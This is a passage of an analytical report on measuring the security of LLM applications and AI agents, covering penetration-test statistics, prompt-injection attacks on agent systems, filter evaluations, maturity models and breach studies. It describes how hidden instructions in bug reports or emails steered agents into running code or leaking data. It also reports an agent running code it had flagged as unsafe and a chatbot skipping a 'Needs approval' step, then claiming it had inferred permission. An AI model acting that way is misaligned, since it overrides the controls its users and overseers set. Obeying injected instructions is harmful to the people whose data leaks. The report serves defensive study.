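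| Hossain and colleagues; Yan | Approval decisions | During one short session |

None of these studies tracked participants after they returned to work. There also seems to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 that compared LLM applications built by developers with and without security guidance. It is therefore unclear whether training makes such applications safer.

Of the ways to change what developers do, the sentence asking them to store the password securely has the best support and takes the least effort. It worked as a reminder within the task, and a company could add a similar sentence to every request for an LLM feature. It might work less well there, because password storage has well-known solutions that a developer or a good AI tool can look up, whereas "limit what the assistant can do" requires someone to work out what this particular assistant needs.

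## Penetration tests and scans of deployed systems

By sending a hostile email to a company's support assistant, a tester can find out whether the assistant will leak the company's price file. Tests like this avoid the main weakness of surveys, which rely on what people such as the security chief believe. But someone has to choose which systems to test, and those systems are seldom typical.

### What Cobalt's testers found

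Cobalt, whose opinion surveys found widespread worry about generative AI, also publishes results from the penetration tests it sells. It removes details that could identify clients, and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, analyses the records. The Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 16,500 tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. In AI and LLM applications, testers rated 32% of their findings as high risk, compared with 12% across all tests.

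Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) concludes that AI applications produce high-risk findings at 2.7 times the rate of conventional software. This rate is the share of findings that are high-risk, so it doesn't show how many serious flaws an application has. Suppose testers find 10 flaws in a chatbot, 3 of them serious, and 50 in an old web shop, 6 of them serious. The serious share is 30% for the chatbot and 12% for the shop, but the shop has twice as many serious flaws.

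Cobalt also reported the 32% figure in its 2025 edition, and presents the ratio as having held for two years. Both editions pool several years of tests and almost certainly share many findings, so the second figure only weakly confirms the first.

SQL injection made up 19.4% of the findings in AI and LLM tests in 2024, more than any other flaw, according to Cobalt. Next came insecure output handling (14.5%), prompt injection (11.5%), and stored cross-site scripting (9.7%), in which an attacker leaves code on a website to run in other visitors' browsers. This seems to support Elliot Ward of Snyk, who worried most about old web flaws around the models. The sample may be small, though. The lowest total that would produce all seven percentages in Cobalt's chart is 165 findings. SQL injection would then account for 32, which could come from a handful of carelessly built applications.

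### How many flaws get repaired, and how fast

The repair rate is the share of testers' findings that customers have repaired. Cyentia Institute gives a rate of 38% for high-risk findings in AI and LLM applications, the lowest for any type of test but up from 21% a year earlier. Part of that rise may come from older findings that customers have repaired since the previous edition.

| | AI and LLM applications | All software tested |
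|---|---|---|
| Findings rated high risk (2026 edition) | 32% | 12% |
| Serious findings repaired (2025 edition) | 21% | 69% |
| High-risk findings repaired (2026 edition) | 38% | 86% at the typical organisation |
| Time to repair serious findings (2025 edition) | 19 days (mean) | 37 days (median) |

In the 2025 edition, which allows a fairer comparison of repair rates, Cobalt reports that customers had repaired 69% of serious findings across all tests and 21% of those in LLM tests. The 86% and 38% are harder to compare because the 86% describes a typical organisation, whereas the 38% apparently pools the findings of all organisations, so a few customers with many open flaws could lower it. The times aren't quite comparable either, because the 19 days are a mean and the 37 days, which SC Media reports for 2024, are a median.

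LLM findings are therefore the least likely to be repaired, but those that are repaired are repaired unusually fast. This pattern can arise because the findings are recent, even if nobody treats LLM flaws differently. Suppose a company repairs half the serious flaws in each of its products after 20 days and the other half after 200 days.

| Time since the test | Repair rate | Mean time for the flaws repaired so far |
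|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 20 days |
| 365 days | 100% | 110 days |

Cobalt's LLM findings are probably more recent than its other findings, because it began testing LLM applications only in 2022 and companies have adopted many more of them since. If testers examined a company's web shop a year ago and its chatbot last month, the company will appear to rush through the chatbot's easy flaws and neglect the harder ones, because it has had less time to fix them.

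This can't plausibly explain the whole gap. To lower the repair rate from 69% to 21%, about 70% of the LLM findings would have to be too new for anyone to have had time to repair them (0.69 × 0.30 = 0.21), which is hard to believe of records going back three years.

Cobalt's own explanation is that customers repair what is easy and can't repair a model that belongs to someone else. Its chief technology officer, Gunter Ollmann, says in Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* that the low rate comes largely from problems inside the models. This is plausible for prompt injection. But SQL injection, insecure output handling and stored cross-site scripting together made up about 44% of the 2024 findings, and a company can usually repair those in its own code. (The 44% covers flaws of every severity, so the serious ones that remain open may be a different mix.)

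The way a tester describes a flaw may also affect how soon the company fixes it. A finding that the model obeys instructions in emails may stay open for years. If the tester instead reports that the assistant can send any file to any address, the company can close the finding by removing a permission.

Cobalt's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), the company's page on the same report, uses a better measure of speed, the half-life, which is the number of days an organisation takes to repair half of all its findings, including those still open. For high-risk findings it is 10 days in the top tenth of organisations and 249 in the bottom tenth. Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* adds that the median organisation takes 39 days to resolve high-risk findings. These figures cover all kinds of software. Only 38% of high-risk AI findings are repaired, so the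 mean of 19 days for the repaired ones gives little idea of how long a typical flaw stays open.

### Why more reports may mean more testing

Counts of reported flaws also depend on how many people are looking. In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its products. If twice as many people search the same chatbot, they will probably report more flaws, even though the chatbot is no less secure. The total on a bounty platform can also rise because more companies have joined, or because existing customers now let outsiders test their AI products. Dividing the number of valid reports by the number of AI products open to testing would adjust for the added products, but not for how hard people searched.

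A fall in reports can be just as misleading. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* mentions that cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, closed its bug bounty in January 2026. Closing the bounty ended paid reports but did not make cURL any safer.

The agent software OpenClaw came out in November 2025. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that by late April 2026 it had over 100 entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, 46 of them rated high or critical. It was also one of the most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, so many people had reason to examine it. A rival with far fewer entries may be much safer or may just have attracted much less attention.

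### Inside two proprietary agent systems

Detailed accounts of individual tests show how a system with several controls can still fail. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two tests that their team at IBM Research carried out in 2025. The team first tested a system that read bug reports on GitHub and proposed code fixes, then one that let users build and publish their own agents. For the first test, the developers provided the source code and a separate copy of the system to attack, which the team says saved time but wasn't necessary.

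In the first system, anyone who could file a bug report could steer the assistant. The attacker could hide the instruction from the developer who approved the report for processing. A list of permitted commands was supposed to limit the damage, but some of those commands could start other programs. Poor isolation then let the testers reach copies of other code projects. Even when an attack failed, the assistant's detailed replies helped the attacker improve the next attempt.

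The second system ran whatever code its users supplied, with weak isolation and no limit on outgoing connections. It also kept data from earlier sessions that later users might be able to read. In one case the model identified a program as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway.

Eykholt and colleagues asked the developers what protections they had in place. The first team replied that a user who marks a report for the assistant is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". This assumes very broad consent, even though part of the report is invisible. The team had also relied on cloud infrastructure that had safely hosted ordinary software, but its monitoring ignored the attack because the commands came from a trusted internal service. The second platform's designers had expected users to add safeguards before deploying their agents.

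Eykholt and colleagues conclude that developers often leave security to the model, through vague prompts, or to end users who can't fully judge the risks. Both tests support the point about users. "Often" is the researchers' own judgement, since two systems are too few to show how common the habit is, and the paper doesn't explain how the team chose them. These products had serious weaknesses despite stricter development and review, but without a comparison group the tests can't show whether review helps.

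The researchers also read OpenClaw's code as it stood in February 2026 and found more layers of defence than in the two systems from 2025. But its main session still ran without isolation by default, and its rules applied at so many levels that users could easily misconfigure them. The researchers recommend ready-made isolated environments that developers can connect with a simple call. These would help developers who know little about prompt injection, which is a more realistic aim than turning every developer into a specialist.

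### Four open-source agents under the same attacks

Pirch and colleagues compared four agents in a way that removes some of the luck from such tests. They chose the project with the most GitHub stars in each of four categories and generally kept the recommended settings. They tried 16 attacks on each agent. Each attack began with either a message from someone the agent's owner allowed to contact it or a malicious skill, which is an add-on that tells an agent how to do a task.

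Before each attack, the researchers restored the agent's virtual machine to the same clean state. They determined whether the attack succeeded by monitoring the operating system for the forbidden event, such as a change to a protected file, instead of relying on the agent's report.

| Agent | Main idea of the design | Attacks that applied | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features | 16 | 16 |
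| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a restricted environment | 16 | 11 |
| IronClaw | Security first | 12 | 7 |
| Nanobot | Small amount of code | 15 | 7 |

Pirch and colleagues attribute IronClaw's result to its focus on security and its shorter list of features. But Nanobot, whose developers mainly wanted to keep the code small, was also vulnerable to seven attacks, although more of the 16 applied to it. Nanobot's isolation is off by default, but the researchers switched it on, as the documentation recommends. Users who leave it off presumably have less protection.

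Each agent had only some of the available protections. Only NemoClaw filtered network traffic across all its channels, while IronClaw restricted the files and web addresses that many of its tools could reach. None of the four isolated one tool's output from the next tool, so hostile text from a web page could influence whatever the agent did afterwards. Pirch and colleagues argue that combining the protections already found in different projects would improve security without new research.

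Two attacks worked on all four agents. In one, a person who was allowed to chat with the agent read another user's conversations. In the other, the agent sent messages to people it had no reason to contact. If a support desk used one of these agents, a customer might read another customer's complaints, and the agent might send the price file to a stranger.

The counts don't measure how safe the systems are, because the 16 attacks aren't a random sample of what attackers do. The researchers also counted an attack as successful if it worked once in up to three attempts, so a success in the table means that the attack is possible, but a failure doesn't rule it out. An attack that works 30% of the time would be counted as a success about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), and one that works 10% of the time would be counted as a failure about 73% of the time (0.9³).

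Most of the tests used one open-weight model, Qwen 3.5. When the researchers repeated the attacks on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, most still worked, though some had to be reworded. This supports their view that the weaknesses lie mainly in the software around the model. The model did have some effect, since one of these attacks failed with GPT-5.5 within the budget.

### What "needs approval" means in practice

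Many organisations in the surveys relied on a person's approval before an agent acted. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined how users set such permissions in five commercial products and reviewed 21 systems proposed by researchers and developers. From late May to early June 2026, they tried Anthropic's Claude chatbot and Claude Cowork, and OpenAI's Codex and ChatGPT's chat and agent modes.

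The products tended either to ask the user for approval repeatedly or to let a model decide. In the Claude chatbot, a user could set an action to "Needs approval", but the chatbot once created an email draft under that setting without asking. A record in the browser showed that the software had marked the action as not requiring approval. An unsent draft does little harm, but a security manager who had chosen that setting would truthfully answer in a survey that her company requires human approval, even though the chatbot did not always ask for it.

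Claude Cowork did not let users revoke a session's access to a folder once they had granted it. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a browser on a remote computer, had no permission settings for that browser. Codex had clearer controls. Its automatic review was off by default, and users who turned it on could turn it off at any time, but they could not enable it for only some of the tools in a session.

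Michael and Roesner could only observe these products from outside, and suppliers may have changed them since. When they asked Claude why it hadn't requested approval, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the browser record doesn't depend on that account.

Michael and Roesner checked whether 21 proposed systems required little work from the user, defined rules precisely, and enforced them without leaving the decision to a model. None fully combined all three qualities, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. That ability matters to a company when an assistant's job changes but its old access remains.

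### Filters that miss attacks

Companies can also buy filters for a model's input and output. For *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, Palit and Woods (2025) searched for such tools in the summer of 2024 and found 13, nine of them proprietary. They could test only seven, the four open-source tools and three of the proprietary ones. (One paragraph gives four proprietary tools, but the tables list three.) Lakera gave the researchers free access, while other suppliers offered no trial or didn't respond.

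Palit and Woods wrote or generated 500 prompts, 379 of them attacks and 121 harmless. They ran the prompts with and without the instructions of the application that each tool was supposed to protect. The table shows the results with those instructions. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, as a comparison.

| Tool | Attacks detected | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 71% | 14% |
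| LLM Guard | 56% | 36% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 48% | 7% |
| LangKit, similarity scanner | 45% | 15% |
| Vigil | 42% | 4% |
| Calypso AI Moderator | 32% | 10% |
| LangKit, canary scanner | 14% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo as a judge | 99% | 86% |

The seventh tool, Rebuff, took several minutes per prompt in this part of the test and didn't finish. GPT-3.5 Turbo caught nearly every attack because it flagged almost every prompt as an attack, so it would also block most customers.

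Attacks make up a far smaller share of the messages in a mailbox than of the prompts in this collection. Suppose a support desk receives 10,000 messages, of which 10 are hostile. At the rates in the table, Lakera Guard would catch about 7 of the hostile messages and flag about 1,400 harmless ones. About 0.5% of the flagged messages would be attacks, compared with the 94% that Palit and Woods report for the collection.

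That example is probably too pessimistic, because the researchers made 30 of the harmless prompts resemble attacks. On a separate public collection, Lakera Guard again detected 71% of attacks but flagged only 0.7% of harmless prompts. That rate would produce a manageable 70 or so false alarms among the 10,000 messages. But the second result may overstate the tools' accuracy, since Palit and Woods suspect that suppliers had trained some of them on the public collection.

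Detection also depended heavily on how the researchers had generated the attacks. Lakera Guard caught every attack from one generator and about 17% of those from another. An average detection rate is therefore a poor guide to how well a tool will detect attacks designed for a particular company.

The tested products date from 2024, and suppliers may have improved them considerably since then. The untested products may be worse, because a company that is confident in its filter has more reason to let outsiders test it. But they may also be missing because their sales teams ignored a request from a university.

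### Missing controls and weak ones

In a survey, each of these filters would count as a control. About a third of Darktrace's respondents reported filtering prompts or otherwise controlling inputs and outputs, and some of them may use a product that misses half of all attacks. Tests can distinguish a missing control from one that works poorly.

| Type of control | Missing | Present but weak |
|---|---|---|
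| Limits on what an agent can run or contact | IBM's second test: no limit on outgoing connections | IBM's first test: permitted commands that could start other programs |
| Human approval | ChatGPT's agent mode: no permission settings for the remote browser | Claude chatbot: a "Needs approval" setting that didn't always ask |
| Checking for dangerous content | Companies with no filter | Filters that miss many attacks |

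An inventory usually shows which controls are missing and have to be bought or built, but finding the weak ones takes testing. A weak control can even increase the danger, for example if a manager gives the assistant access to more files because a filter is supposed to protect them.

A missing control doesn't always matter. An assistant that can't send mail or contact outside addresses has little need for a filter that looks for stolen price lists. A tester can judge a particular gap only by trying the whole attack and seeing whether something else stops it.

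### Who gets tested, and what a scan can see

Cobalt's customers pay for security tests, so they are probably more careful than most companies. Their repair rate is therefore more likely to overstate than understate how well companies in general deal with flaws. It also excludes companies that never test, since they have no findings to repair. The bias in the share of serious findings is harder to guess, because customers may submit their newest and riskiest applications first.

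The other studies have narrower samples. Michael and Roesner examined two companies' products, and Pirch and colleagues chose popular open-source projects. Popular projects may get more scrutiny and faster repairs, but they also face pressure to add features.

A scan of the internet requires no one's cooperation. The scanner sends a harmless request to many addresses and records which ones reply as an MCP server, which connects models to tools and data, or as a model server, which runs a model for other programs. A server that answers without requiring a login may be open to strangers, but it may also be a public service, a forgotten experiment, or a decoy set up by researchers to watch attackers. The scan can also count a server more than once if it has several addresses.

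The larger problem is that a scan covers only servers reachable from the internet. Suppose a country has 10,000 MCP servers, of which 1,000 are reachable from the internet, and 400 of those require no login (the numbers are invented). A scan would find that 40% of the reachable servers are open, but those 400 are only 4% of all servers in the country. The other 9,000 are inside company networks, where the scan can't check whether they require a login.

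A scan would also miss the weakness in the support desk's assistant. The assistant may have no public address, and the hostile instruction reaches it through an ordinary mailbox that is meant to accept messages from strangers.

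## Maturity models and outside assessments

Someone inside the company, or an outside assessor given access, can find an assistant that a scan would miss. A maturity model helps them judge what they find systematically. It divides the subject into domains, such as governance or testing, and describes several levels for each. A team compares the company's practice with these descriptions and assigns a level.

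MITRE (2023), an American non-profit research organisation, describes the usual routine in the guide to its AI maturity model. An organisation picks an assessment team, answers a set of questions, plans improvements, and repeats the exercise later to measure progress. Levels are normally cumulative. In MITRE's model, according to the security vendor WitnessAI, an organisation reaches a level only after meeting the benchmarks of the level below. The model also covers data, policy and business outcomes, so a high overall level is weak evidence of good security.

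The evidence required for each level matters more than the level's name. The Cloud Security Alliance's model has twelve categories and five levels. To keep assessments manageable, it uses indicators that distinguish one level from the next instead of listing every control an organisation should have. But an indicator only works as long as companies that meet it also tend to have the other controls. A company that adopts the indicators because they are on the list will get a high score even if the rest of its security is immature.

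### Scoring one company

Suppose the company with the support assistant rates itself in five domains from 0 to 3. Level 1 requires proof that a control exists, level 2 that it applies across the company, and level 3 that the company checks and improves it. (The scale is invented, like the company.)

| Domain | What the company can show | Level |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy | A signed policy and notes from two yearly reviews | 3 |
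| Approved tools | A current list, which the security team checks against purchases | 3 |
| Staff training | Attendance records from every department | 2 |
| Agent inventory | Nothing | 0 |
| Security testing | Nothing | 0 |

- Average: (3 + 3 + 2 + 0 + 0) ÷ 5 = 1.6
- Lowest domain: 0

Nobody has listed the company's agents, so nobody has noticed that one of them can both open the price file and send mail, and nobody has tested that agent with a hostile email. Yet the average rounds to level 2, and a director who hears "level 2 out of 3" will reasonably think that the company has its AI under control.

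An average can also lead a company to spend money on the wrong thing. Raising training from level 2 to level 3 adds 0.2 to the score, and so does the company's first security test, although only the test could reveal the leak. The average can even rise without the company doing anything. If the model's designer splits the policy domain in two, one for the text and one for the yearly review, the same company gets 11 ÷ 6, or about 1.8.

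The lowest-domain rule exposes the missing controls, but it hides partial progress. A company that has done nothing also scores 0, and the company described above would stay at 0 even after an excellent security test, until it also made an inventory. Managers who get no credit for progress may well stop using the model. The obvious compromise is to report the lowest level alongside all five domain levels.

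AI Era's *Agentic AI Security Capability Maturity Model* (2026) proposes making a domain's effective score depend on other domains. Under such a rule, a company's testing presumably couldn't score higher than its inventory of agents, because the company can't test an agent it doesn't know it has.

### OWASP's scorecard and its grid

OWASP has published a similar scorecard, the AI Maturity Assessment, and a model that works quite differently. Cycode's *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared* (2026) dates the assessment to August 2025. OWASP based it on its older maturity model for software. Cyber Compliance Watch lists eight domains in the assessment: responsible AI, governance, data management, privacy, design, implementation, verification and operations. Each has three levels and two streams, one for establishing a practice and one for measuring and improving it.

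The invented company would score well in governance and badly in verification, the domain that includes testing. An average across all eight domains would also include fairness and transparency, which are worthwhile but don't affect whether an attacker could steal the price file with a hostile email.

The other model, the Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model of June 2026, is part of OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance*, a guide for developers, security staff and decision-makers. The model places each agent on a grid instead of producing one score. One axis describes the agent, and the other describes how well the organisation governs it.

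The first axis covers, in order, shadow AI, vendor-controlled assistants, platforms that work with the customer's data, agents that staff assemble without writing code, agents that execute code, and agents that the organisation built itself. The second axis has four levels in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026). The last column of the table gives possible evidence for each description.

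| Governance level | What OWASP describes | What an assessor could ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No formal recognition that agents bring risks of their own; minimal logging | – |
| 1 | Pilots without defined limits, under a generic AI policy with occasional attack exercises | The policy and the report of an exercise |
| 2 | Formal policies, human approval of high-impact decisions, a named owner, logs and periodic monitoring | Approval records, logs and the owner's name |
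| 3 | Continuous monitoring, kill switches and rules that software enforces | A live dashboard and a demonstration that the kill switch works |

Published descriptions disagree about the size of the grid. Infosecurity Magazine lists six types of agent and four governance levels, while Cycode counts nine types and five levels, for a total of 45 cells. Cycode's count is probably the complete one, at least for agent types, because the magazine says that this axis extends to multi-agent and federated systems, which none of its six types covers.

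Suppose the support desk built its assistant on a no-code platform. The assistant acts on the company's real data, and the company has a general AI policy but runs no attack exercises, so its governance reaches level 1 at best. Ariel Fogel of the vendor Pillar Security, who co-led the report, presented the grid with green cells where governance matches the agent, yellow cells where the security team may not see everything, and red cells where an organisation shouldn't operate at all. According to Cycode, a few combinations are off limits below governance level 3.

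Infosecurity Magazine reports that a company in a bad position on the grid can either invest in controls designed for agents or cut the agent's permissions and autonomy until the existing controls suffice. Companies generally improve their scores on a scorecard by adding things, but here the support desk could improve its position by making the mail login read-only, which may take an afternoon.

Dag Flachet, a co-founder of the software security company Codific, told ReversingLabs that the highest level of an activity may not be the right target for every organisation. A chatbot that can only repeat what is on the company's website doesn't need a real-time dashboard.

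The grid also has weaknesses. It sorts agents largely by who built them and how, which is an imperfect guide to the damage they can do. EchoLeak, for example, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, a vendor's product that would presumably fall near the harmless end of the axis. An organisation can also place only the agents it knows about. John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the OWASP project, told organisations to begin by discovering the most advanced agents they use, which the invented company would be unable to do.

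### Who checks the answers

Saleme's *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis* objects to the grid for a different reason. It calls the grid the clearest two-axis picture in the field but argues that it needs a third axis, for who validated a company's claimed level. On the current grid, a company that rates itself level 2 occupies the same cell as one rated level 2 by an outsider.

The AI Maturity Assessment has the same limitation. Centraleyes' *OWASP AIMA* explains that it is a self-assessment and not a certification programme. Security Careers Help notes that organisations can choose between two styles of assessment, one of them lightweight.

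Self-scoring is inexpensive, and a team that only wants to find its own weak spots has little reason to inflate its score. It has more reason to do so once a customer or regulator asks for the result. Even an honest score can be wrong. Leaders in the SANS survey reported more protection than practitioners did, so a company's score may depend on who fills in the form.

An outside assessor applies the same standard to many companies and can ask to see the logs. The longest-running example of this kind of assessment is the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a study of how organisations secure the software they make. An assessment has typically taken about a month of a consultant's time and more than a dozen interviews. The assessors ask open questions and infer from the answers which activities the organisation carries out, so it is harder for the organisation to claim credit for something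 it doesn't do.

Interviews still have limits. The developers whose list of permitted commands failed against IBM's testers would have sincerely described it to an assessor as a working safeguard.

BSIMM's levels also mean something different from those in OWASP's models. *Exploring the Shift* distinguishes descriptive models, which record what organisations do, from prescriptive ones, which measure organisations against an idea of what they should do. BSIMM is descriptive, so if few organisations keep an inventory of their agents, a company without one will look normal.

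### What BSIMM's assessors found

The 16th edition of the study covers 111 organisations. Black Duck (2026), the security company that runs it, says AI is now reshaping security priorities more than anything else.

| | Previous edition | 16th edition |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 121 | 111 |
| Developers they employ | 270,000 | 223,700 |
| Increases that Black Duck links to AI | Research groups that develop new attacks (about 30%); adversarial tests (more than 100%) | Use of attack intelligence (10%); risk ranking to decide where AI-written code is safe (12%); custom rules for automated code review (10%) |

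These organisations have about 2,000 developers on average, and they care enough about software security to let an assessor in. Even so, Black Duck reported in the previous edition that most of them had yet to define the new attack surface (the points open to attack) that AI created.

The newer increases are smaller than they look. Black Duck's announcement gives percentage changes without the number of organisations behind them, and the pool shrank between the editions. Suppose 40 of the 121 organisations used attack intelligence before, a share of 33%. A 10% increase could mean either of two things:

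- 10% more organisations: 44 of 111, or 40%
- A share that is 10% higher: 36% of 111, or 40 organisations

On the second reading, no additional organisations took up the activity. Organisations also join and leave between editions, so even a real increase doesn't show that any particular company improved.

It is also doubtful how much of this concerns AI. In the previous edition, Black Duck listed gathering attack intelligence among five activities already in the framework that could help with AI security, and it says the 16th edition didn't change the framework's structure. An organisation could therefore presumably get credit for the activity by tracking ordinary attacks. Black Duck's assessors may have heard in the interviews that AI was the reason, but the percentage can't show that.

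The three increases don't measure how well something like the support assistant is protected. Two are about code that AI writes. The third is about knowing which attacks are going around. Those could include prompt injection, but knowing about them doesn't restrict what the assistant can open or send.

### Requirements that a company can fail

A maturity model measures how far along a company is, whereas a standard sets requirements that the company either meets or doesn't. The UK's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, which DSIT published in January 2025, has 13 principles, under which "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The requirements include covering AI security in staff training, keeping an inventory of AI assets, testing systems before deploying them, and giving an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function.

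The invented company meets the first of these requirements and fails the next two. Its excellent policy can't make up for those failures, just as it couldn't under the lowest-domain rule. The requirement on permissions is the one that would have protected the price file, and it is much more specific than DSIT's survey question about "practices or processes".

ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a European Standard, EN 304 223. This gives buyers in different countries one document to cite in a contract. Both the code and the standard are voluntary.

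Turning advice into a requirement still leaves some room for interpretation. An assessor can confirm that a test took place, but a routine website scan might be accepted as one. The requirement on permissions is also open to interpretation, because somebody has to decide which permissions the assistant needs.

With certification, an outsider makes that decision. AI Era leaves certification to two standards, ISO 42001 and AIUC-1. ISO 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, but a well-managed organisation can still have a badly configured assistant. AIUC-1 is narrower and more relevant here. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also offers insurance for AI agents, and it combines an audit of controls with technical tests of the agent. The tests are worth little unless they are repeated after model updates.

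It is hard to know how many companies follow any of this, but DSIT's survey of late 2025 suggests an upper limit for the UK code. A business that knowingly followed the code would presumably have been among the 24% that reported practices for managing AI risks. The share following the code is probably far lower, since a business could answer yes while doing much less than the code requires.

### Whether a higher score means fewer incidents

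The main objection to maturity models is that nobody seems to have followed companies for several years and shown that those with higher AI security scores have fewer incidents. Without such a comparison, a score measures how closely a company matches the designers' idea of good security. That idea may be right. Least privilege, for example, has a clear mechanism, and a company doesn't need a long-term study to know that a read-only login can't send mail. But each level combines many practices whose effects nobody has measured, so it's unclear whether a company at level 3 is safer overall than one at level 2.

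The usual reply is that the field is too young, which is fair going by Cycode's dates. OWASP's AI Maturity Assessment is from August 2025, and the four other models Cycode compares are from May and June 2026. Even if researchers had scored companies when the oldest model came out, a two-year follow-up would not end until August 2027.

BSIMM has existed since 2008, so maturity models in general are old enough to have been tested for whether higher scores go with fewer incidents. But BSIMM's pool of 111 organisations may be too small for such a test. Suppose that over two years 20% of low-scoring organisations and 10% of high-scoring ones have a serious AI incident, so that a high score goes with half the risk. If the 111 organisations were split into two equal groups, the margin of error on the difference would be about 13 percentage points, which is more than the 10-point difference. The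 study could easily miss a halving of risk, which any security chief would welcome.

Surveys that ask about both safeguards and incidents are quicker, but they can't show whether the safeguards prevent incidents. The investment firm Georgian asked 252 technical decision-makers which AI incidents their organisations had experienced in the past year, and it explicitly declines to draw a causal link between guardrails and incidents. Companies that use more AI have more that can go wrong, and they may also have bought more safeguards, so safeguards and incidents could rise together even if every safeguard works. In the same survey, 67% of the organisations furthest along in deploying AI said adoption had moved ahead of their security, compared with 55% overall.

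Companies with higher scores may also detect a larger share of their incidents, which can make them look worse than companies that had more. For example, a low-scoring company that has 20 incidents and detects 25% of them reports 5, while a high-scoring company that has 10 and detects 80% reports 8.

Assessors could avoid much of this by sending the same hostile emails to an assistant at every company they score. The results would be ready within weeks and wouldn't depend on what each company had noticed or chosen to report. If assistants at level 3 companies leaked files as often as those at level 1 companies, the levels would need rewriting.

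## Incident records and breach studies

Nobody has yet sent the same hostile emails to assistants at many companies, so records of real failures are the nearest substitute for that test. For each failure, it helps to know which control was missing and whether people already knew of the threat, because better information might have prevented an attack nobody had described but would have done little for a company that knew about the attack and had no working control.

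### IBM's breached organisations

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) covers 600 organisations that suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed 3,470 people who knew about those breaches. IBM, which sells security products, sponsored the study and analysed the results. The 2025 edition was the first to cover the security of the organisations' own AI. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) gives the figures from the next edition, which used a new sample.

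| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations studied, all of them breached | 600 | 602 |
| Had a breach involving an AI model or application | 13% (about 78) | 21% (about 126) |
| Of those, lacked proper access controls for AI | 97% (about 76) | 92% (about 116) |
| Of those, had such controls | 3% (about 2) | 8% (about 10) |

IBM's 2025 report doesn't give the number of organisations the 97% is based on. The numbers in brackets are calculated from the percentages, assuming everyone in the group answered.

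The rise from 13% to 21% may not mean that attacks on AI became more common. The researchers choose organisations by judgement, not at random, so they warn that margins of error don't apply to their results. In the 2025 edition, another 8% of organisations didn't know whether their breach had involved an AI system. If all of those breaches had, the 2025 figure would also have been 21%, so better detection alone could explain the increase.

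Most of the threats were already known. In the 2025 edition, 30% of the organisations with an AI breach reported a supply-chain compromise, 24% model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's answers), 21% evasion, 17% prompt injection and 15% poisoning. Researchers had described all five before March 2024, and access control is much older than language models.

It is less certain that the organisations named the attacks correctly. The 24% for model inversion would be about 19 organisations, which is a lot for such a specialised attack. When Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners what had happened to their AI systems, few described an attack on machine learning. IBM's interviewees were closer to the events, but the report doesn't show how the researchers checked the attack labels.

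IBM (2025) also announced that 60% of AI-related incidents led to compromised data. The report's chart has no category for compromised data. It gives 31% for unauthorised access to sensitive data and 29% for loss of data integrity, which add up to 60%. Organisations could report both, so the share with at least one could be anywhere from 31% to 60%.

### Why the 97% does not show a cause

According to IBM's 2025 announcement, "ungoverned systems are more likely to be breached". To test this, researchers would also need to know how many organisations lacked the control and had no AI breach. The following table uses invented numbers for 10,000 companies that use AI.

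| Invented numbers | AI breach | No AI breach | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access controls for AI | 97 | 9,603 | 1% |
| Access controls for AI | 3 | 297 | 1% |

In this example, the control made no difference, and 97% of the breached companies lacked it because nearly all companies did.

Now suppose half of the 10,000 companies had the control and the breached companies were still split 97 to 3. The risk would be 1.94% without the control and 0.06% with it, about 32 times lower. A researcher who saw only the breached companies couldn't tell these two situations apart. Even the difference in risk in the second situation wouldn't prove that the control prevented breaches, since companies that restrict access to AI probably take other precautions too.

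IBM's *AI-powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 40% of all the organisations studied used access controls on AI models and data. That would be about 241 organisations, and about 10 of them had an AI breach.

- With access controls: 10 of 241, or 4%, had an AI breach
- Without them: 116 of 361, or 32%, had one

This is much better evidence for IBM's claim than the 97%, but it has weaknesses. The two questions may not have used the same definition. An organisation whose AI has just leaked data is unlikely to call its controls "proper", even if it would have a month earlier. Every organisation in the sample had also suffered some kind of breach. If organisations with AI access controls are larger and have more breaches of other kinds, those other breaches would bring many of them into the study and make AI breaches look rare among them.

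"Access controls" is also a broad term here. Emerging Europe reports that IBM's definition includes role-based access and multifactor authentication. Role-based access could have kept the support assistant away from the price file, but multifactor authentication would not have stopped the email about the late invoice, because its sender never had to log in.

### Eleven attacks and five old principles

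Case studies can show in more detail which control was missing. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks on real agent products and identifies the established security principle or principles that each one violated.

| Principle | What it requires | Attacks that violated it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Sensitive data must not reach places where it doesn't belong | 11 |
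| Least privilege | A component gets only the permissions its task needs | 6 |
| Complete mediation | The system checks every request, and no request can bypass the check | 3 |
| Tamper resistance | The parts that enforce the rules are protected against changes by an attacker | 2 |
| Allowing for human error | The design expects people to approve or configure things wrongly | 2 |

These counts come from the paper's own table. Its text assigns the principles slightly differently for a few attacks.

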